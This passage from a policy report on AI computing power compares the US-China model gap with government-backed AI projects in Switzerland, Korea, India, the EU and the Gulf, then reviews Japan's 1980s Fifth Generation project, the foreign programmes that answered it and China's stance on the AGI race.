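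If compute matters less than its advocates claim, the gap should stay near 8 ECI points or shrink, even as American companies keep multiplying their compute. Chinese developers with older chips should keep pace with those with Blackwell chips, and losing rented capacity should delay new models by weeks at most. If compute explains the gap, it should grow, first on hard private tests that developers cannot tune their models to. Chinese companies should also have to ration access to their best models, and the developers that relied most on foreign data centres should fall behind their Chinese rivals.

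Chinese developers are only months behind their American rivals despite having a small fraction of the Americans' computing power. This suggests that a state programme that adds a few per cent to a follower's compute is unlikely to change the follower's position much. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding compute at the frontier, where there is no one to copy.

The remote-access rule should provide a better test, because it could suddenly reduce the capacity available to Chinese developers, some much more than others. The 90-day period for existing providers ends in mid-February 2027. The rule may also help American developers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no loss because other customers are waiting for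 the chips. If those customers include OpenAI or Anthropic, American gains in compute could widen the gap as well as Chinese losses, and any estimate of the effect of compute would have to count both.

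## National programmes in Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of America's computing power. Most other governments that want their own AI models have even fewer chips, and no company like DeepSeek or Alibaba to use them. A few have backed models trained from scratch whose size and test scores are public, so it is possible to judge what public computers have produced. The best documented of these models, Switzerland's Apertus, scored well below private models trained with about the same amount of compute.

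CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, whereas in January 2023 there was only one such project worldwide. Four in ten of these countries have only one project. CNAS classes 59 per cent of the projects in its index as infrastructure, 32 per cent as models and 9 per cent as data. About 40 per cent of the model projects train a model from scratch. Most of the others whose starting point is known adapt a foreign open-weight model, most often from Meta's Llama family.

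CNAS judges that all the models trained from scratch "lag far behind the frontier". About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Switzerland's Apertus

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The larger model learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

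6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The *Apertus* technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates the model's training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. This is higher than the short formula gives, probably because it includes some operations that the formula leaves out. The table compares this estimate with the compute used in other developers' training runs.

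| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Compared with Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 times |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 times |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 10 times |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (rough) | 74 times |

Alps was a capable machine for the job. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours on 2,048 to 4,096 chips, which gives the share of peak speed the team achieved:

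6 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed

6.74 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.1 × 10²⁵ ≈ 32%

The same calculation gives 34 per cent for DeepSeek's V3. The Swiss figure is slightly too favourable, because the 6 million hours exclude failures and downtime. In the team's speed tests, 4,096 chips working together each processed 723 tokens a second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days without a break, but the team estimates that repeating the run would take about 90 days, including overheads.

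The first run took several months because the engineers were still learning how to use the machine for training. Slow file storage held up the run, a fault in Nvidia's driver made speeds unpredictable, and a bug in the operating system crashed some of the computers. The engineers fixed or worked around each problem, which gave the centre experience that few public supercomputing centres have.

Alps could have handled a larger training run. With all its chips working at 40 per cent of peak speed, it could have matched the compute estimated for GPT-5 in about six months and for Grok 4 in almost four years. Scientists in other fields could not have used the machine during that time.

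### The same compute, lower scores

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters as the larger Apertus model and was trained on about the same number of tokens, so training them took nearly equal compute. Before post-training, Apertus averaged 67.5 per cent and Llama 67.3 on the Apertus team's tests of general language understanding. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, Apertus scored 65.2 and Llama 75.9.

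The gap widened with post-training. The next table gives the percentages Hernández-Cano and colleagues report for the finished models. These include Llama 3.3, Meta's later version of the same size. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Like Apertus, it is *fully open*, meaning its developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
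|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Common sense in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

On the science questions, which each have four possible answers, Apertus scored only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The team points out that, unlike Apertus, most of the other models had gone through reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and programming.

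Apertus was already behind on MMLU before post-training, so post-training cannot explain that gap. The team used only openly available text and removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including text collected before they opted out. About 40 per cent of the remaining text was in languages other than English. Both choices probably lowered Apertus's scores on English exams. Openness alone is a poor explanation, since OLMo 2, which is also open but does not focus on many languages, beat Apertus on all three English tests with fewer than half the parameters.

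The larger model in Switzerland's Apertus family seems to have gained little from its size. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised Apertus's MMLU score before post-training by 3.6 points, from 61.6 to 65.2, while the same step in Meta's Llama 3.1 family added 12.5 points. The larger Apertus model took nearly nine times the compute, so a bigger public machine might not have helped much without changes to the data or the method.

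Llama 3.1 70B scores 125.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 24.5 points below GPT-5, which came out a month before Apertus. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that gap is about 21 months of progress. Apertus was weaker than Llama on most of these tests, so it was probably further behind GPT-5.

Apertus could still have contributed to frontier AI through its methods, which anyone can copy. In experiments with small models, the team's design and training choices made training 30 to 40 per cent more efficient. That equals less than half a year of progress if methods improve threefold a year, and gains in small models may disappear in large ones. No frontier developer is known to have adopted this combination of choices.

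### What the Swiss wanted from Apertus

When the team released version 1.5 of Apertus in July 2026, Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). At the first release, Martin Jaggi, another leader, said the team aimed to provide a "blueprint" for a trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive model, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The team wanted models that respected the rights of the training texts' owners, worked in many languages and were open to inspection.

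The language results are mixed. Swiss universities trained Apertus on text in 1,811 languages, and in the team's tests it translated Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages, better than Llama 3.3. Translating from one written variety of Romansh into German, it scored 44.7 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, while Llama scored 35.6. But Llama, a large general model, answered more questions about Switzerland correctly, even though the Swiss team wrote that test and gave it in five languages, including Romansh.

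The evidence on authors' rights is stronger. To keep the model from reproducing its training texts, the team used Goldfish loss, which leaves out some tokens when adjusting the model, so that it never trains on a whole passage. They then planted book passages in the training data up to 128 times each and prompted the model to continue them. Its continuations were generally no closer to the originals than they were for books it had not seen. It did reproduce most of a passage in 22 of 10,672 tests, always from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays or the Bible. Slightly different versions of these works appear all over the web, so the model can learn from one version the words left out of another.

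The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents on its own computers, and CNAS reports that the adapted version translates them better than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. This suggests that Apertus is good enough for the work, but it is weaker evidence that Switzerland had to train its own model, because an adapted Llama might have done just as well. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, and researchers at EPFL have built medical models on it.

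Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5 as the first model with additional training. The larger model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, which added roughly 13 per cent to its training compute. It can now read images and reason before answering. The technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), lists contributors who worked on reinforcement learning for programming, reasoning and images, a kind of training the first version lacked.

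*Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, by the web agency Liip, describes an early outside test of several models on 20 questions. Apertus 1.5 answered 15 well, the first version 13 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 19. The two-question improvement over the first version could easily be chance.

### The European Union's AI factories

The European Union's *AI factories* combine public supercomputers for AI with free help for companies and researchers. One example is 1HealthAI in Santiago de Compostela, funded by Spain, the region of Galicia and the EU. It will have its own AI supercomputer and an experimental machine for work on human, animal and environmental health. CNAS puts the budget at $97.1 million and still lists the project as in development.

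The Stargate campus in Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 1HealthAI's entire budget would buy about 3,100 H100-equivalents, fewer than the number of chips the Swiss used for Apertus. Some of the budget will also go on staff and services. A machine of this size can train specialised models for medicine or farming. Training a frontier model on it would take many years, and the sponsors do not intend to use it for that.

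The EU also plans much larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Their effect on frontier AI will depend heavily on who can use them. DeepSeek trained V3 on half as many chips as the Swiss had at the peak of their run, and its chips had slower connections. If European officials divide a large machine among hundreds of projects, it may serve science well without producing a leading model. A single experienced developer could come much closer to producing one. Mistral, which has probably trained on a public supercomputer before, is the obvious European candidate.

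### South Korea's contest

South Korea has a more ambitious goal than Switzerland and wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its science ministry runs a contest, the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, for national models built from scratch. A consortium led by SK Telecom released its entry, A.X K1, in December 2025.

A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, a common design that saves compute. Its training text came to about 10 trillion tokens:

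6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a third of the compute used to train Apertus and about 3 per cent of the speculative figure for GPT-5. Low compute alone doesn't rule out a strong model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP five months earlier, and it scores 140.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 10 points below GPT-5. But Moonshot had much more experience with such models, and CNAS counts A.X K1 among the models far behind the frontier.

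The consortium finished the project in about four months, including 73 days of pre-training, first on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and later on 1,536. SK Telecom bought its own chips and A.X K1 was part of the project's "data track", so the government's grants probably did more to supply training text than computing power.

This makes the contest a weak test of what state-supplied compute can do, though it may have changed how companies used their own compute. SK Telecom could have rented out its chips or used them for smaller commercial models. The contest gave it a reason to train a large model and brought in partners. Krafton, a games company, helped design the post-training, and Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also took part. SK Telecom's plans from before the ministry announced the contest would help show whether the contest led it to train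 the model sooner.

The country's other aim is to rely less on foreign companies' closed models. A.X K1 helps with that, because SK Telecom published its parameters under a licence that lets anyone modify them and use them commercially. How much it helps depends on whether Korean companies find it good enough to choose over a downloaded Chinese model. The National Information Society Agency evaluates models on national benchmarks, but it also awarded one of the grants, so tests by someone without a stake in the project would be more credible.

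### India's chips and languages

India hosts 11 projects in CNAS's index, more than any other country. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the mission's computing facility had 38,000 chips by early 2026, all supplied by American companies.

If all 38,000 chips were as fast as H100s and could work as one machine at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could match GPT-4's training compute in about 15 days and Grok 4's in just over a year. On paper, India has enough chips to train a model well beyond Apertus. But it is hard to spread one training run across several sites, as China found, and lending every chip to one developer would leave none for the rest of the country. The total is also only about 2 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of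 2025.

India's government has concentrated on languages, because frontier models serve much of the population badly. Sarvam, a state-supported developer, builds models that handle text, speech and images in all 22 national languages. Joshi reports that rural patients can use one of these models through WhatsApp to get medical advice and book appointments, even on slow connections. For a patient who cannot read English, this may be more useful than a model that scores higher on science questions. Figures on how many people use the service and how often its advice is wrong would show how well it serves its purpose.

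In February 2026, the Emirati technology group G42, an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India. That equals about 8,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, or 4,000 if it is for 8-bit. The funding is Emirati and the chips are American, but the machine will operate under Indian rules and its data must stay in India.

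### The Gulf as investor and customer

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that CNAS could find. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Some of this has gone into open-weight models that promote Arabic culture, including Falcon, Jais and K2 Think. Its strategy otherwise differs from Switzerland's and South Korea's because Emirati funds also buy American chips and shares in American AI companies.

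The UAE worked with both American and Chinese suppliers until 2023, when the Biden administration restricted exports to the country because of its close ties to Chinese technology firms. G42, the main company carrying out the UAE's plans, moved towards American partners, and the UAE aligned its security standards with Washington's. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. Joshi describes G42 as state-owned in one place and private in another, and the company is not clearly either.

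Large Gulf budgets do not always buy much computing power. The Abu Dhabi government's operational sovereign AI cloud works out at about $354,000 per H100-equivalent, 11 times the cost at Abilene, so most of the budget must cover other things. The project is meant to make Abu Dhabi the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, and the consulting firm Deloitte is helping to implement it. The cloud serves ministries and regulated industries, and one of its main purposes is to keep their data inside the emirate.

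Emirati investment abroad is more likely to affect frontier AI. Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of the first shareholders in OpenAI's Stargate, and the partners also plan a campus in the emirate. In both cases, Emirati money supports a developer already at the frontier. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, also relies on American chips.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. At Abilene's price, a tenth of the reported $148 billion would buy about 470,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had received them all at the end of 2025, on top of the 1.74 million it had, it would have been ahead of schedule by:

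365 × ln(2.21 ÷ 1.74) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 63 days

By the same method, the entire Alps supercomputer would have put OpenAI less than two days ahead, and India's 38,000 chips about six days. But the share of the $148 billion that has reached frontier developers is unknown, and the one-tenth share is only an illustration. The total is also uncertain, and some of it may be promised money, as in CNAS's own figures.

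The two-month figure also assumes that the chips would not otherwise have gone to another frontier developer and that nobody else would have paid, though OpenAI's partners have raised money elsewhere. Gulf money would most clearly have sped up frontier AI if it paid for a data centre or power plant that had no other backer. The contracts for individual sites would show whether it did.

The UAE wants these investments to provide income to replace oil and gas. Joshi argues that its stakes in American companies also work as a kind of insurance, because Washington is less likely to cut off a large investor. But the policy has made the UAE more dependent on the United States.

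### Keeping access to AI

Other governments gained a stronger reason to worry about supply in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to a draft paper by Woodward and Rogoyski, which has not been peer reviewed, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning.

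A government could prepare for another such order by training its own model, as Switzerland did, or by downloading an open-weight model and running it on machines in its own country. Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can control how models are run, and the data and rules involved, but that almost none of them can train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

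Running a strong model takes far fewer chips than training one. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 trillion bytes of memory. An H200 holds about 140 billion, so 20 of them could hold one copy. A few dozen would leave some memory for computation, and could keep a model much stronger than Apertus available to a ministry in an emergency. Serving a whole country would take many more.

The weakness of this plan is political, because the strongest open-weight models now come from China. A government that distrusts Chinese suppliers, or fears American objections to using them, may not want a Chinese model in its hospitals and tax offices. Meta's Llama is still the most common starting point for national models, but Chinese models, which were almost absent from the index before 2025, now appear in the projects of six countries. A downloaded model also becomes outdated if its developer stops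 publishing new versions. A country that has trained its own people can keep improving the model it has, which is one of the better arguments for projects like Apertus.

Chips are harder to replace than models. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April 2026, though some may not have named their suppliers. If Washington stopped exports, installed chips would keep working, but their owners could not replace or add to them.

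CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends thinking in terms of "partial sovereignty". Joshi calls a similar approach "managed interdependence" and cites as a model the supercomputer that G42 is to set up in India. The deal gives India another source of money and lets it set the rules for the machine. It does less for India's security of supply, because the chips still come from an American company. The UAE's experience in 2023 shows how quickly the US government can restrict them.

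## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programmes that answered it

The programmes of the 2020s are too recent to judge fully, but Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1994, and historians have since studied its results and the foreign programmes started in response. American officials used the project to win funding for research they already wanted, but neither they nor the Japanese built the reasoning machines they had promised.

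### What Japan announced

For decades, Japanese companies had built computers following American and British designs. In 1979, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) commissioned a three-year study of what should come next, and in October 1981 the ministry announced a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. The name "Fifth Generation" placed them after four earlier generations, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors.

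MITI and a group of companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, picked 40 researchers, all under 35, from companies and government laboratories. They were to spend three years on basic research, four on building the main parts and three on a complete prototype.

ICOT based its work on *logic programming*, in which a program is a set of facts and rules. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks who Anna's grandparents are, the computer looks for facts that satisfy the rule, and the proof it finds contains the answer. Each step in such a proof is a logical inference. A typical workstation of the time made about 100,000 inferences per second. ICOT wanted 100 million to a billion, and planned to reach that speed by having many processors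 work on a proof at once.

MITI began a separate project in January 1982 to build a supercomputer for scientific calculation, with a target of 10 billion arithmetic operations per second. Foreign observers sometimes confused it with the Fifth Generation project.

The British press reported that the Fifth Generation had a ten-year budget of £330 million, about ¥120 billion at 1983 exchange rates. The project cost a little under ¥57 billion (about $320 million), roughly half as much. The larger figure may have included money that MITI hoped companies would contribute. Even in the most expensive year, the project's budget was less than 1 per cent of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development.

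### How foreigners read the plan

In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the American computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that many people, including many Japanese, believed Japan had relied too much on imported science, and that this hurt its self-respect and its prospects. He thought the country was trying to stop copying. On this reading, Japan wanted to contribute original research, which is a different aim from defeating the United States.

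The book he was reviewing, *The Fifth Generation* (1983), was much more alarming. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence, an American invention, as it had taken over other industries. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying rules people have written.

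*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the American response, reports that other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little" while Congress took him very seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) as one of the bodies that could meet the Japanese challenge. DARPA had funded his work for years, and he had helped found two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which won contracts under the programme that followed.

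### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money for computer research well before Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. He had made a larger budget a condition of taking the job in 1979. He believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for major advances, and that cuts in the 1970s had left university researchers short of funds. He proposed a big new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was presenting its plans.

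In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified the spending by citing competition with Japan and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main foreign threat in the proposal. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "critical problems in defense". Kahn's three fields of research stayed the same while the threat changed, which suggests that he chose the research first.

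Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had taken the wrong technical path. Cooper later told Roland and Shiman that he nevertheless used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument.

In April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, accused DARPA of seeming indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended a "substantially higher" sum. Congress approved the programme that December.

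Some of the concern inside the government was genuine. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, worried about the Fifth Generation, and Japanese companies were taking over the memory chip market. Ronald Reagan's military buildup also made defence research easier to fund. Roland and Shiman name the Japanese project as one of four causes of the programme, along with Kahn's technical ideas, Reagan's policies and Kahn's working relationship with Cooper. They consider it futile to guess what would have happened without any one of them. Japan's project probably did more to increase the budget than to shape the research.

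### The MCC consortium

American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled that when he heard about the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming" and wrote to the heads of computer companies. Partly because of his warnings, William Norris of Control Data Corporation called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. MCC opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies, which shared the cost of research and the rights to its results.

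Only part of MCC's work was a response to the Fifth Generation. Its members chose to study computer architecture, software, computer-aided design and chip packaging. Japan's success in selling chips explains the last two better than its plans for reasoning machines do. Forty American companies founded another cooperative in 1982 to fund basic semiconductor research at universities.

In 1984, Congress reduced the damages that research consortia such as MCC could face under competition law. Many of MCC's founding members did not want government money because they expected it to bring paperwork and interference.

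### Britain and the rest of Europe

Japan invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project. A British government mission attended the October 1981 conference and concluded that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach at home. The following year, the government appointed a committee under John Alvey, a technical director at British Telecom, to work out how to do so.

Alvey (1983) says in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* that the government formed his committee in response to the Japanese programme. But the industry secretary, speaking in Parliament, credited British computer companies, which had asked for the committee because they feared foreign competition (Hansard (1983)). The junior minister John Butcher had also told Parliament that Britain already supported research in these fields, though "in a rather fragmentary way" (Hansard (1982)). Researchers had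 ideas ready too. According to Keliher's thesis on the decision, a workshop in Abingdon had a proposed programme by January 1982, three months after the Tokyo conference.

Japan therefore seems to have influenced the British decision more directly than the American one. The project gave ministers both a model and a reason to act, and the companies and researchers welcomed the money. The resulting Alvey Programme paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software engineering, expert systems and the ways people use computers. According to the reference entry *Alvey Programme*, the government gradually reduced the programme's scope and funding from 1988.

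The case for Japanese influence is weaker for ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, began bringing together the heads of 12 large electronics companies around 1980, before MITI's announcement. Those companies were losing sales to American as well as Japanese rivals. The Fifth Generation project strengthened an argument Davignon was already making.

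Japan may have had more effect on how Europeans organised research. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven writes that European companies and universities had very little contact, even within one country. He considers the change in how governments sponsored research the project's main effect abroad. He was writing an evaluation for ICOT, which had an interest in a favourable verdict, but both Alvey and ESPRIT did require the kind of cooperation he describes. Sweden also founded an institute of computer science in 1985 in response to ICOT.

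| Programme | Years | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1994 | ¥57 billion (about $320 million) |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion from the federal government |
| MCC, United States | From 1983 | $300 million in the first eight years |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984–1990 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government |
| ESPRIT, first phase, European Community | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it public |

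DARPA and MCC's members together spent about four times as much as Japan did on the project they were answering.

### What the Japanese machines did

ICOT built five types of working parallel inference machine. Its researchers also wrote a database system, a program for legal reasoning, an automatic theorem prover and software for biology. But the machines failed commercially because ordinary computers soon did the same work faster and more cheaply.

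Specialised hardware has to keep ahead of general-purpose processors, and in the late 1980s those were becoming roughly 50 per cent faster every year. Suppose a special machine starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one and its makers don't improve it. Its lead lasts:

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7 years

A team that needs four years to design and build a specialised machine has used up most of the time before general-purpose machines catch up. ICOT improved its designs, but Intel and workstation makers could spread the cost of each new chip over a huge number of customers.

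The programming language caused a different problem. In ordinary logic programming, a computer that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. This is hard to manage when many processors work at once, so in ICOT's language, KL1, a process commits to one rule as soon as that rule's opening conditions hold and discards the alternatives. This makes parallel programs practical, but a program can miss an answer that follows from its own rules. ICOT had chosen logic programming because a program's rules would determine its answers, and it lost much of that advantage with KL1.

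The project trained a generation of Japanese researchers and helped create the field of parallel logic programming. ICOT was also right that computers would rely on many processors working together. This happened in the 2000s, when engineers could no longer make single processors much faster without overheating them. Engineers developed the successful parallel chips from ordinary processors and graphics cards, however, and drew little on ICOT's machines. Today's AI models learn from data instead of applying human-written rules, so faster machines for logical inference would probably not have brought them much closer.

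### What the American programme delivered

DARPA promised Congress three applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, lists them as robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. Cooper had insisted on applications because he thought Congress would not pay for research alone.

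DARPA fell short of measurable goals in its plans. The Army's vehicle was supposed to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, planning its own route and avoiding obstacles. DARPA estimated that this would require an expert system that could apply 7,000 rules per second, when existing ones could apply 50 to 100. The programme never produced such a vehicle.

Speech recognition came closer to its goals. Kahn's proposal of May 1983 called for a system that could understand any speaker in an office, in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. By late 1989, the Sphinx system recognised 1,000 words with 94 per cent accuracy at close to normal speaking speed. DARPA had also wanted a 500-word system for noisy places such as cockpits, but researchers still could not make one work.

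Some of the software was useful. By the late 1980s, the Navy was using two of the planning systems extensively. In 1990, American forces used DART, a program for scheduling transport, to help move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. DART produced schedules in hours that had previously taken planners days or weeks. But engineers had to build each expert system for its own task, and nobody managed to write the general software that Kahn had hoped the military could adapt to many tasks.

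DARPA did best with parallel computers. It supported Intel's Touchstone project and Thinking Machines, a start-up whose Connection Machine had up to 65,536 simple processors. In May 1991, a Touchstone machine with 128 processors set a speed record of 8.6 billion operations per second. Roland and Shiman credit DARPA with helping to convince a sceptical industry that massively parallel computing had a future. They are less impressed with what people could do with the machines. Many problems, including most of those in the AI of the time, had to be solved one step at a time, so thousands of processors helped little. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

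As AI research produced disappointing results, DARPA's managers made raw computing speed the goal. They joined other agencies in a new programme in high-performance computing for science, which Congress backed with a law in 1991. The Strategic Computing Initiative ended in June 1993 with little public notice.

*ARPA and SCI*, a later review of the same history, suggests that many of the goals were premature. This was very hard to foresee, although two members of a Defense Science Board panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted in 1984 that AI was ready. Brooks instead recommended powerful microcomputers, which commercial demand was already improving. Kahn had given little thought to the personal computer, but research spending in that market eventually far exceeded DARPA's billion dollars.

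### The Earth Simulator

Japan alarmed Washington again in 2002, this time with a finished machine, the Earth Simulator. NEC built it in Yokohama for climate and earthquake research, and it ran the standard supercomputing test at about 36 trillion operations per second, nearly five times the speed of the best American machine. Jack Dongarra, one of the compilers of the Top500 ranking, called it "Computenik", after the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Americans again used a Japanese achievement to argue for more funding, and in 2004 Congress authorised more money for supercomputers at the Department of Energy. IBM's Blue Gene/L regained first place for the United States that November, but IBM and a Department of Energy laboratory had announced the machine in 2001, before the Earth Simulator was running.

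### Where the comparison with today fails

MITI and DARPA bet on methods that nobody had tested at the scale they planned. There was no evidence that a computer making a thousand times as many inferences would be noticeably more intelligent. Today's developers have scaling laws to guide them. A developer with a large stock of chips can still produce a disappointing model, as Meta did in 2025, but a government that buys AI chips now has much better reason to expect a return than Japan had in 1982.

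The failure of special-purpose hardware is also a poor guide to the present. In the 1980s, ordinary processors had the mass market, so they improved fastest. Now companies buy so many AI chips that Nvidia can pay for rapid improvements to them.

Private money already dominated computing as a whole in Kahn's time. Roland and Shiman put the federal share of American spending on computer research at about 15 per cent in 1979, down from two-thirds in the 1950s. AI was an exception because companies saw little profit in it and its leading university laboratories depended heavily on DARPA. A billion federal dollars over ten years could therefore change the direction of the field. OpenAI spent about five times that on research computing in 2024 alone, so a government would need far more money to have the same influence today, even adjusting for inflation.

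## Whether belief in a race changes what states and companies do

American officials used Japan's Fifth Generation project to win money for research they already wanted, so a race narrative can be useful even to people who don't believe it. Today's narrative is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people, and *superintelligence*, which would far surpass them. Many American officials and executives think whoever builds either one first could dominate everyone else.

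Assessing the race narrative means testing three claims: that states are racing, that their leaders believe they are, and that this belief makes them spend faster or take less care. There is plenty of evidence that American leaders have believed in a race, but much less that China's government is racing towards superintelligence. The belief has changed American export policy, but its effects on company spending and safety rules are harder to establish.

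### What China's government wants

In July 2017, China's State Council published a national plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) summarises its aims as using the "first-mover advantage" and building a "world science and technology powerhouse". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's October 2018 order to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The March 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites two more signs that Beijing treats AI as strategic: the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment, and a Reuters report that the government had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

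Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to raise growth and deal with demographic problems, and it resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015. The five-year plan commits only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something quite ordinary. Several prominent Chinese scientists also think that AGI will need a body, which makes them less inclined to rely solely on larger language models.

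Some of Transformer's evidence is weaker. It notes that Z.ai has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but a shortage of chips and capital could explain that gap even if Beijing badly wanted AGI. Transformer also says that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI programme would need. The national computing network would partly centralise it, but the forecast that inference will take most of China's computing power by 2030 fits AI adoption better than a race to superintelligence.

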